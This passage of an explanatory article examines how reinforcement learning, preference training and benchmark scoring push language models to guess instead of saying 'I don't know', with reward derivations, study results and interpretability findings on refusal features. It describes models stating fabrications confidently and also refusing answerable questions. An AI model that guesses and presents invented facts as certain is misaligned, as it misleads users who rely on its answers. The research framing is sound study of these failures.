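These results show that RLHF can damage a model's answer probabilities without doing the same damage to the confidence it states when asked. They don't show that RLHF improved stated confidence, because Tian and colleagues didn't measure it in the same models before RLHF. The results are compatible with the scarcity of hedges in ordinary answers, because a model may be able to give a reasonable estimate on request and still write "14 March 1931" without qualification when nobody asks about its confidence.

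Better calibration also didn't always make a model better at identifying its errors. Tian and colleagues scored how well each confidence measure ranked answers by their likelihood of being right, with 1 as the best score. On trivia, ChatGPT's stated confidence had half the calibration error of sampling but ranked answers only slightly better, scoring 0.879 against 0.869. With stated confidence instead of sampling, the ranking score fell from 0.950 to 0.937 for GPT-4 and from 0.865 to 0.793 for Llama 2 70B Chat. Much of the calibration gain came from more realistic numbers overall, which help a user decide how far to trust the model in general but not which answers to check.

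## Why does reinforcement learning on right answers encourage guessing?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't reward a confident tone, as preference training can, because it scores only the final answer. But the usual reward gives "I don't know" the same zero as a false answer. A guess can therefore score higher than abstaining but never lower, so training can increase the number of false answers along with the number of correct ones.

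### One point or nothing

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. If a model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}\mid\text{guess}]=p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 0=p,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}\mid\text{decline}]=0$$

Guessing scores better on average than declining whenever $p$ is above zero. A model that knows nothing about Ingrid Solheim's birthday can name any day of the year and be right one time in 365, whereas declining always scores zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that, whatever the model believes about the answer, some guess scores better on average than declining. One of the possible answers must be right, so their chances of being right add up to at least 1, and at least one of those chances is above zero.

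The proof identifies the behaviour that earns the most reward. How strongly training pushes a model towards it depends on the algorithm.

### Eight answers to one question

A common algorithm for this stage is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's reward $r_i$ becomes a score called its advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}$$

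Here $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Say the model gives eight answers, of which two are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer scores +1.73. Each wrong answer scores −0.58, and so does "I don't know".

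GRPO therefore reinforces attempting an answer over refusing, because the seven attempts average +0.08 while the refusal scores −0.58. This happens even though it doesn't reward a wrong answer more than an honest refusal. If the model decides early in its response whether to attempt the question, training strengthens the decision to attempt, which leads to some wrong answers.

The scores change with the difficulty of the question:

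| Right answers out of eight | Score of each right answer | Score of each wrong answer or refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

When no answer in a group is right, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. If each guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, this happens in about 98% of groups of eight answers. Hopeless questions therefore create little pressure to guess. Most of the pressure comes from questions the model sometimes gets right, which developers tend to select for this stage. Attempting those questions is usually sensible, but the habit does harm if it carries over to questions the model has no real chance of getting right.

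*KARL* (2026) proposes a method for teaching models to abstain. In its pilot study, rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy, even on tasks unlike those in training, but eliminated abstention.

However, average reward at the start of training doesn't always predict how a model will end up behaving. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a model that judges whether a Python function is correct. The model can call the function buggy and supply an input that makes it fail, which a test can confirm, or call the function correct, which no test can prove. The paper compares a reward given only when a checker confirms the failing input with a "lottery" that has the same expected reward at the start of training. Training under the two rewards can lead to opposite outcomes. A plausible reason is that a model can learn to find real bugs but can't learn to improve its odds in a lottery. The simple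 derivation shows which way training pushes a model that sometimes declines to answer, but not how far or how fast its behaviour will change.

### Benchmarks reward the same habit

Developers also use benchmark scores to choose between models, datasets and training methods. Kalai and colleagues argue that this selects for guessing even if no single training stage rewards it, because most benchmarks use the same right-or-nothing scoring.

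They examined ten influential evaluations from four leaderboards, and nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The nine include multiple-choice exams such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA, competition mathematics, the programming test SWE-bench and the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but its main score is accuracy.

The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, while a "fair" reply containing factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest refusal could therefore score lower than a partly made-up answer.

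Such scoring can block an improvement, as the researchers' consistency check shows. In this check, a model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. On SimpleQA, it lowered the accuracy of all four commercial models they tested by 3 to 13 percentage points, but it also lowered the share of wrong answers by 10 to 32 points. A developer who compared only accuracy would reject the check for every model.

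The survey shows how these benchmarks assign points, but not how much weight developers give them. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below the older o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, so a developer can resist the pressure to maximise accuracy scores. The concern about guessing also applies more to some of the ten tests than to others. A user who asks for a software fix generally wants an attempt and can run the program to see whether it works, but cannot check an invented birthday that way.

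### Refusals that disappear

The derivation predicts that a model trained only on solvable problems will stop declining unsolvable ones. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. They used PPO, an older method that, unlike GRPO, doesn't score answers against a group average, so any effect would not be specific to GRPO.

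For some of the tests, OpenAI's o3-mini turned solvable problems into unsolvable ones, for example by deleting a necessary fact. In one original problem, somebody writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them, leaving an average of 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. Without the words "starting from 1", there are many possible answers. A model with the standard training assumed there were 18 numbers, which isn't stated in the problem, and answered 37.

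Refusals fell in every model on all three sets of unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards, although the prompt told it to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The models did not refuse very often even before training, and training eliminated most of the refusals they did make.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point:

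| Model | Word problems declined, standard training | Word problems declined, with 10% unanswerable | Factual questions declined, standard training | Factual questions declined, with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |

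This is good evidence that the reward, rather than reinforcement learning as such, caused the loss of refusals. The smallest model needed 30% unanswerable problems in its training data before it learned to decline. Adding these problems lowered accuracy by up to 5 points on four mathematics tests, and by 3 to 10 points on a fifth that has only 40 problems.

The factual results don't establish the researchers' conclusion that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge. Every question in that set is unanswerable (one is "where are all aliens located?"), and the study has no matching set of answerable factual questions, so a model that had learned to decline anything outside mathematics would also score 99%. These questions also differ from the one about Solheim, which has an answer that the model may not know. Only the exact words "I don't know" in the final answer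 box count as a refusal, so a model that explained what was missing in other words would get no credit.

### More right answers and more wrong ones

Figures for commercial reasoning models fit the same pattern. OpenAI (2025) trained its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The system card for o3 and o4-mini compares them with the earlier o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The last column below is what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers from 100%:

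| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

The subtraction assumes that OpenAI's "hallucination rate" is a share of all questions. OpenAI doesn't state this explicitly in the card, but its SimpleQA figures for o4-mini are close to those Kalai and colleagues obtained when they counted wrong answers as a share of all questions.

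On PersonQA, the share of questions left unanswered was 29 percentage points lower for o3 than for o1. The share answered correctly was 12 points higher, and the share answered wrongly was 17 points higher. Of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, o1 gave a wrong answer to 30% and o3 to 80%, leaving the rest unanswered. OpenAI says o3 makes more claims, and so produces both more accurate claims and more hallucinated ones. It attributes o4-mini's poor result to its size, because smaller models know less about the world.

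The comparison can't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference between o1 and o3, since both models went through it and OpenAI didn't publish what else changed. In the card, OpenAI calls for more research into the cause. PersonQA is also an internal test, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) could find no further details of it. He doubted that the result justified the dozens of headlines about it.

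### False statements on the way to a right answer

Rewarding only the final answer can reinforce false statements even when that answer is right. A reasoning model may write several paragraphs before it answers, and GRPO gives every token of the response the same advantage. If the model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, corrects itself and then answers the question correctly, training makes the whole response more likely, including the sentence about Arizona.

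Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models learn these false statements. They trained six open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo families on 3,609 questions each from TriviaQA and QuALITY, sampling eight responses per question. The QuALITY questions are about stories and articles, and the researchers first trained the models on those texts.

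From responses that ended in a right answer, they had GPT-4.1-mini pick out false statements, checking them against the story or the web. When one of the researchers rechecked 200 of the TriviaQA statements by hand, 98% were indeed false. Each statement became a multiple-choice question with the falsehood as one of four options. The memorisation score measures how much more often the model chooses it after the update that rewarded it:

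$$m(h)=\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{j=t+1}^{T}a(M_j,h)\;-\;a(M_t,h)$$

$h$ is the false statement, $M_t$ is the last checkpoint saved before the update, and $M_T$ is the final one. The value of $a$ is 1 if a checkpoint chooses the falsehood and 0 if it doesn't. If checkpoint 4 rejects the statement about Arizona and three of the four checkpoints after the update choose it, the score is 0.75. If checkpoint 4 and all the later checkpoints choose it, the score is 0. Averaging over later checkpoints excludes falsehoods that a model starts choosing but soon rejects again.

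A model's answers usually become more uniform during reinforcement learning, which could raise this score for any falsehood the model tends to produce. As a control, Atmakuru and Goyal collected false statements in the same way from 1,000 questions that they never used for training. They also collected some from training responses that ended in a wrong answer. The table gives average scores across the six models, in percentage points:

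| Source of the false statements | QuALITY | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Training responses with a right final answer | +5.66 | +4.01 |
| Questions never used in training | +0.47 | −0.13 |
| Training responses with a wrong final answer | −0.17 | −1.98 |

Averaged over both sets, the rise was 4.83 points for rewarded falsehoods and 0.17 points for the control. The last row is further evidence that the reward caused the rise, because the same kind of statement in the same training run became no more likely, or less likely, when the final answer was wrong.

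The score was almost the same whether or not the model retracted a false statement later in its reasoning. On TriviaQA, it was 3.8 points for retracted statements and 3.9 for those left standing, and the gap was not statistically significant for any model. The reward makes both the false statement and its correction more likely, but a later question about the same fact may produce the false statement without the correction. Mislabelling could have narrowed the gap, as a manual check found that about one label in ten was wrong.

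The score was highest for falsehoods from hard questions. GRPO's group-normalised rewards may explain this, because a right answer gets a reward of +2.65 when it is the only one among eight and +0.38 when seven of the eight are right. The general effect doesn't depend on GRPO, though. PPO gave similar average scores, and a mild penalty for drifting from the starting model lowered them by only about half a point.

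The researchers also replaced one of the wrong options with "None of the above". After training had rewarded a falsehood, the models chose this option 7.23 points less often on average. The average change was 0.07 points for the control statements, and for statements from responses with a wrong final answer, the models chose the option about 8 points more often. Shi and colleagues found a general loss of refusals, whereas here the models became less likely to reject particular falsehoods that had earned a reward.

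In a sample of responses with right answers, between 27% and 55% of the sentences contained a false statement, depending on the model and question set. But a rise of 4.83 points means that training changed the model's choice, on net, for only about one rewarded falsehood in 20.

Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that multiple-choice questions are also a limited test of what a model will say unprompted. The options often don't include the truth. When the researchers checked the QuALITY questions, they found no true options, and the models chose the falsehood 61% to 80% of the time even before the update. Choosing the most familiar of four false options doesn't show that a model would state it unprompted. A manual check of 200 TriviaQA questions found 39 that did offer the truth. On these, the model shifted from the truth towards the falsehood during training, choosing the truth 15 times instead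 of 27 and the falsehood 14 times instead of 8, though the sample is small.

The researchers also measured how likely the models were to generate each falsehood when asked the question without answer options. This probability rose sharply after the update for rewarded falsehoods but not for the control. Nobody has yet counted how many extra false claims reach users in this way.

### When reasoning improves recall

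In the same experiments, two passes of reinforcement learning over the training data raised accuracy on held-out questions by an average of 8.93 points on QuALITY and 3.22 points on TriviaQA. Writing out related facts can help a model retrieve the one it needs, and a draft answer gives it something to check.

Whether this benefit appears may depend on the training recipe. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared 12 released reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts. They grouped the models by whether developers had used SFT on worked reasoning, reinforcement learning, or one followed by the other:

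| Training for reasoning | Models | Change in SimpleQA accuracy | Change in TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 points | +2.2 to +4.0 points |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 points | −29.9 to −5.6 points |
| SFT only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 points | −16.0 to +1.7 points |

The researchers conclude that the full sequence reduces hallucination, while either stage alone increases it. But they measured accuracy, which a model can raise by attempting more questions, as o3 did on PersonQA. The gains in the top row could therefore have come with either fewer or more wrong answers.

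The losses are also hard to interpret because not every wrong response is a fabricated fact. Some of the weaker models repeated the same flawed line of thought until they ran out of space, without ever giving an answer. This repetition appeared in 15% to 18% of the wrong responses from DeepMath-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning only, and in about 6% of those from GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both stages. DeepMath-Zero also gave a final answer that didn't match its own reasoning in more than 4% of its wrong responses, compared with 1% for GLM-4-Z1-32B.

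Yao and colleagues didn't train any models themselves, so the three groups differ in data, size and developer as well as in recipe. The Qwen3-32B comparison uses the same network with reasoning switched on and off, so it measures the effect of reasoning while answering, not the effect of the training that taught the model to reason. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes the effect of the full sequence on hallucination as still under debate.

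Longer reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause of extra fabrication. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on invented terms and entities, for which any definite answer is a fabrication. Reasoning models did worse than others when asked what these meant or when and where they occurred, but were more likely to decline when asked whether they existed. Letting models reason for longer did not raise the fabrication rate, and GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at the medium reasoning setting than at the low one. However, very long reasoning often hit the length limit, which complicates the comparison.

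*HalluWorld* (2026), which checks models' statements against a controlled reference world, found little change either. GPT-5.5 hallucinated in 4.8% of cases with reasoning disabled and 4.8% to 5.0% with it enabled. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hallucinated in 7.2% of cases without reasoning and 7.7% to 8.1% with it, and most of the increase came from questions about causes. These results make the training reward a more likely source of guessing than the length of the reasoning, though neither benchmark varies the reward.

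Nor does a reasoning model have to answer everything: in the SimpleQA test by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions.

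## How does a tuned model learn to say that it does not know?

A base model already has an internal signal that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones. A tuned model can learn to decline by linking that signal to a refusal. Developers can train this directly by fine-tuning on "I don't know" answers, which prevents many fabrications about obscure subjects. The method works much less well when the subject is familiar but the model hasn't learned the particular fact, and it usually makes the model decline some questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

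### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Kadavath and colleagues had to train a base model before it could predict whether it knew an answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the same information inside the network without changing it. They asked Google's open Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

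The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites the model's activations $x$ at one token as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed dictionary:

$$x\approx b+\sum_j a_j d_j$$

Each direction $d_j$ is called a feature, $a_j$ is how strongly it is active, and $b$ is a constant. Most features are inactive at any one time. For each feature, the researchers compared how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names. A feature active on 90% of known players and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85 for players. A feature's overall score is its lowest score across the four kinds of name, so a feature that distinguishes known from unknown names only for players ranks low.

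The best features worked for all four kinds. One, the known-name feature, was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another, the unknown-name feature, was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names while adding a multiple of one feature's direction to the activations. The unknown-name feature produced refusals almost every time, and it also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. The known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it otherwise declined to answer questions about.

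Both features came from the base model, yet they steered the chat model, which suggests that fine-tuning connected refusals to an existing familiarity signal. However, the added amounts were about twice the normal size of the activations, and the outcome depended on the amount. Without steering, the model gave a birthplace for a little-known player called Leo Barnhorst. With moderate steering it declined, and with stronger steering it described him as a professional soccer player. Refusals also fell sharply when the researchers stopped the model's weights from writing to the unknown-name direction, which is better evidence because nothing was added to the activations. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

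The features also affect recall. Some attention heads in later layers move facts from a name to the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. The unknown-name feature reduced these heads' attention to the name, even for familiar names. Ghosal et al. and Dang et al. linked a similar loss of attention to errors after SFT, so the same signal may be involved in both refusing and forgetting.

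A model can recognise an entity and still get facts about it wrong. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Gemma 2 2B has familiarity features that work across languages. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering also worked on this false belief.

### A default refusal that recognition switches off

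*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers gave the model the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball", but when they asked this as a question in a chat, it apologised and said it had no definite record of him.

In this account, the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so they are on by default in every chat. Unfamiliar names activate them further. Features for known names and known answers suppress them, which lets the model answer. Michael Jordan's name activates these suppressing features, but Batkin's does not. When the researchers artificially activated the suppressing features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they inhibited those features for Jordan, the model sometimes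 answered with words such as "Hypothetical".

This arrangement can fail when a name is only half familiar. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the known-answer features, which held back the refusal even though the model couldn't name one of his papers. Inhibiting those features strongly enough made the model decline. It declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. The same failure could occur with Ingrid Solheim if hundreds of plant catalogues mentioned her but only the obituary gave her birthday. Her name might be familiar enough to switch off the refusal, and the model would then guess the date.

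Anthropic bases this account on close study of a few prompts, and some results didn't fit it. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, whereas a similar intervention in Gemma did make that model refuse questions about famous players. Anthropic's researchers also had to activate the features much more strongly than normal to get interesting effects, which they take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

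### Do other models refuse by default?

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found the opposite default in Qwen3-1.7B. Of the 784 test questions, 153 concern obscure facts that were probably in the training data, such as who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. Qwen got about two-thirds of these wrong and declined none. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly every question of that kind names a year. If unfamiliarity alone triggered refusals, Qwen should have declined some of the obscure questions too.

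Qwen seems to answer by default, but a recent date can make it refuse. The date can't be the whole cause, because Qwen declined only 147 of the 393 recent questions that it failed to answer correctly. A simple classifier trained on Qwen's activations was about 10 points more accurate at predicting which of these questions it declined than a classifier that saw only the question.

Steering changed how Qwen's answers began more than how they ended. Steering towards refusal made nearly all wrong answers open with words typical of a refusal, such as "As of", but only about 30% ended as refusals. In the rest, the model went on to answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the activations had the same effect. The strongest steering away from refusal turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers and hardly any into right ones, so the model had rarely refused questions it could answer correctly.

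Kazei groups Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma and Claude as models that refuse by default, because Llama declined 97.5% of the recent questions it failed to answer correctly. That evidence is weaker, since a strong tendency to refuse questions with recent dates would produce the same figure.

A study of ten instruct models with 3 to 14 billion parameters found a pattern closer to Qwen's. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured which way a model leans just before it writes its first token:

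$$\Delta(x)=z_{\mathrm{answer}}(x)-z_{\mathrm{decline}}(x)$$

Here $z_{\mathrm{answer}}$ is the highest logit among tokens that would begin an answer, and $z_{\mathrm{decline}}$ is the highest among tokens that would begin a refusal. The sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41%.

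The researchers then turned individual attention heads and feed-forward layers up or down to find which ones control $\Delta$. In a typical model, about 5% of them do. Those that push the model towards answering are concentrated in earlier layers. Those that push it towards declining tend to act later, and their correction is often too weak.

This doesn't refute Anthropic's account. Nobody could answer many of these questions, and others come with a passage that lacks the answer, whereas Batkin's sport is a fact that the model just doesn't know. But it also isn't evidence that tuned models generally refuse by default. Post-training probably determines the default, as Kazei suggests, in which case developers can change it.

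### Relabelling what the model gets wrong

Developers usually train refusals by testing the model on questions with known answers, replacing the answers it doesn't know with "I don't know", and fine-tuning on the result. The early papers differ mainly in how they decide what the model knows.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, had the model answer each question once. If the answer was right, they added "I am sure" to the training example. If it was wrong, they either added "I am unsure" after the true answer or replaced the answer with an expression of uncertainty. One attempt is a crude test of knowledge, because a model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option multiple-choice questions right by luck, and those examples are then labelled "I am sure".

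Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, sampled several answers to each question and counted it as known if the share of right answers reached a threshold. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) also uses a threshold, normally set at 100%. The threshold controls how many right answers the model gives up to avoid errors. If a wrong answer loses $L$ points for each point that a right one earns, a model with a probability $p$ of being right should answer when

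$$p-(1-p)L>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

A threshold of 50% makes sense when a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. A threshold of 90% makes sense when the harm is nine times the good. At 100%, a question is labelled "I don't know" even if the model gets it right nine times out of ten, which means losing nine right answers to avoid one wrong one.

Yang and colleagues also tried a graded version that needs no threshold. If nine of ten sampled answers are right, the training set includes those nine answers and one refusal for the same question. Because SFT trains the model to reproduce the mix of responses in its data, the model should learn to decline such a question about one time in ten.

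### What the early results measured

Zhang and colleagues scored their models by average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are the right ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in all six comparisons on subjects that appeared in training, and in four of six on other subjects. The largest gain was for LLaMA-13B on exam questions, from 51.9 to 68.9. On unfamiliar types of factual question, LLaMA-7B scored lower with R-Tuning (74.6) than without it (78.1). The paper also reports accuracy on the questions that the model answered, which rises whenever a model declines the hard ones. Neither measure counts the questions that a model refused but would otherwise have answered correctly.

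Yang and colleagues designed two scores to separate the benefit from the cost. These invented figures show how they work for 1,000 questions:

| Before refusal training | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Declined afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 right | 510 | 30 | 60 |
| 400 wrong | 20 | 120 | 260 |

The prudence score is the share of questions the model now declines, among those it got right neither before nor after training. Here that is 260 out of 380, or 68%. The over-conservativeness score is the share of previously right answers that became refusals, which is 60 out of 600, or 10%. In this example, the trained model gives 250 fewer wrong answers and 70 fewer right ones. The 30 right answers that became wrong make neither score worse, so evaluating the model also requires measuring its accuracy.

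They trained Llama 2 Chat models in this way on 8,000 trivia questions, which markedly improved these scores without much loss of helpfulness. Telling the models in the prompt that they could decline was not enough.

### Errors avoided and right answers lost

A later experiment shows which errors refusal training can prevent. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted Llama 3 8B's wrong answers into two kinds by blocking the model's attention to the name in each question and measuring how much its predictions changed. If the predictions changed little, the model had been guessing without using the name. If they changed a lot, the wrong answer came from something the model associated with the name, such as answering "Chicago" when asked where Barack Obama was born.

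The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 of its right answers and 1,000 refusals, using only questions on which it had guessed without using the name. On new questions, it declined 82% of those it would have answered with this kind of guess. But it was no more likely to decline questions it would have got wrong through a familiar association (28%) than questions it had answered correctly (29.5%).

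Training on the associated errors themselves hardly helped; the model then declined only 33% of them. This is probably because recalling a fact and following a misleading association produce similar activations in the network. A classifier using the last token's activations scored 0.93 at separating right answers from pure guesses, but only 0.69 at separating right answers from associated errors (0.5 is chance).

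The cost of refusal training therefore depends on what people ask about. Cheang and colleagues report how common each kind of answer was for subjects with few and many Wikipedia views. If the same refusal rates held for all subjects, the effect on every 100 questions would be roughly:

| Subjects | Right before training | Wrong before training | Errors avoided | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
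| Least popular | 5 | 95 | 77 | 1 |
| All | 29 | 71 | 52 | 8 |
| Most popular | 52 | 48 | 32 | 15 |

By refusing to answer, the model avoids about 50 errors for each right answer it loses on obscure subjects, but only about two on popular ones. The real refusal rates probably vary with popularity, so these figures are only a guide. Still, a benchmark of obscure questions would make refusal training look better than it would seem to most users.

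Training on examples that match the model's knowledge has a similar drawback. The Recall Rewrite method of Becker and colleagues made their model refuse about half of the requests for biographies. On UnknownBench, which mixes ordinary questions with ones that contain false premises or invented concepts, the method caught the largest share of unanswerable questions in all three parts of the test. However, its refusals were also the least precise, meaning that more of them fell on questions with an answer.

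A better decision rule can reduce needless refusals without retraining the language model. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the outputs of the heads and layers that control $\Delta$. Averaged over ten models and three benchmarks, it reduced refusals of answerable questions from 32% to 13%. Its overall accuracy of 81% implies a much smaller drop, from about 30% to 25%, in the share of unanswerable questions the model would answer. Strengthening the parts of the network that favour declining was less useful, because it reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20% but raised refusals of answerable ones from 32% to 42%.

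Refusal training may also make the internal signal clearer. Llama 3's developers generated refusals for questions that the model answered confidently and wrongly, and Kazei found no equivalent in the published accounts of Qwen3 or Gemma 2. On PopQA, a classifier using Llama 3.2 3B's activations predicted whether the model's answer would be right 25 points better than one using only the question text. The advantage was only 4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 6 for Qwen3-4B, so size doesn't explain the gap. But these are finished models from different companies, and many other differences in their training could explain the gap.

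### Why the labels go stale

The labels describe the model before refusal training, and that training changes which questions it can answer correctly. Yang and colleagues allow for wrong answers that become right, perhaps because training helps the model use knowledge it already had, and for right answers that become wrong through forgetting.

An outdated "I don't know" in the training data teaches a model to withhold a fact it could now give. An outdated answer can do more harm, because imitating an answer it no longer knows encourages the model to fabricate. In the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, a model forgot well-known facts as it learned new ones, and about one in six "known" labels would have been wrong by the end.

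Later stages add to the problem. A developer who tests the base model and trains refusals during SFT may still run DPO and RLVR afterwards, and Shi and colleagues found that RLVR can remove most refusals. Retesting the model between stages would keep the labels up to date, but requires sampling answers to every question each time.

Giving a model access to documents can also change whether the correct label is an answer or a refusal, since the model may find a date that it never stored. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) therefore assigns these labels according to what the model knows with retrieval.

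### Refusing by topic or wording

SFT rewards a model for using any cue that predicts "I don't know" in the training data, even if the cue has nothing to do with what the model knows. For example, Kazei left sports questions out of the benchmark because Qwen3-1.7B got none of 26 right. If a developer relabelled the model's failures on such questions as refusals, every sports question in the training data would have a refusal as its answer. The model could then lower its loss by declining all sports questions, including those it could answer. The same could happen with years, unusual names or a particular phrasing. Including questions the model can and cannot answer for each topic and wording makes such shortcuts less useful.

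A model can also come to rely on an instruction in the prompt as its cue to say that it does not know. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a model with an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions in only half of the prompts. When the model was tested without the instruction, its accuracy on unanswerable questions was zero. The paper recommends putting the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places before every conversation. This is practical advice, but the behaviour still depends on a sentence that another developer may omit.

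Refusals for lack of knowledge can also interact with refusals of harmful requests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares models trained on both kinds in different orders. Training on safety refusals first substantially reduced right answers and general ability, while training on knowledge refusals first preserved both and still taught the two kinds of refusal. The number of right answers lost therefore depends on training order as well as on which questions are relabelled. The researchers suggest that training on safety refusals first can suppress responses in general.

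A high refusal rate is poor evidence that a model recognises what it doesn't know. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found that post-training could raise refusals of unanswerable questions to nearly 100%, but some responses both refused and attempted an answer. The wording and position of the instructions also changed which questions the models declined, sometimes without changing the overall refusal rate much.

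*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) offers a more direct test. The model first answers a set of questions with permission to decline, and then has to answer the ones it declined. If it declines 100 questions and gets 40 of them right on the second attempt, its refusals prevented 60 wrong answers and 40 right ones. If it gets the declined questions right as often as the ones it chose to answer, its refusals are unrelated to what it knows.

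## Can preference and reward training be designed to reduce fabrication?

Later training stages encourage fabrication when they reward detail, agreement or lucky guesses. Developers have instead tried ranking responses by how many of their claims are true, giving credit for admitting ignorance, and rewarding models for stating their confidence accurately. Giving credit for admitting ignorance has reduced wrong answers the most, mainly by turning them into refusals. Ranking by accuracy has sometimes also added correct facts, but those gains have been hard to reproduce. Rewarding accurate confidence hardly changes the number of wrong answers but makes them easier to spot.

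### Ranking responses by their facts

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues replaced the rater who normally judges preference pairs with an automatic fact-checker. They had a 7-billion-parameter Llama model write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. GPT-3.5 split each biography into separate claims, and a smaller model checked the claims against the person's Wikipedia article. They then paired biographies of the same person and marked the one with the larger share of supported claims as preferred. Ten biographies give up to 45 such pairs, which they used to train the model with DPO. They did the same with answers to medical questions.

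Another version needed no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, the Llama model answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group of matching answers. Training then favoured responses whose claims the model was confident about.

The table gives the average number of facts per response, for people and medical conditions that were not in the training data:

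| Llama 2 7B | Biographies, correct | Biographies, incorrect | Medical, correct | Medical, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| DPO, pairs ranked with Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| Meta's chat model (RLHF) | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |

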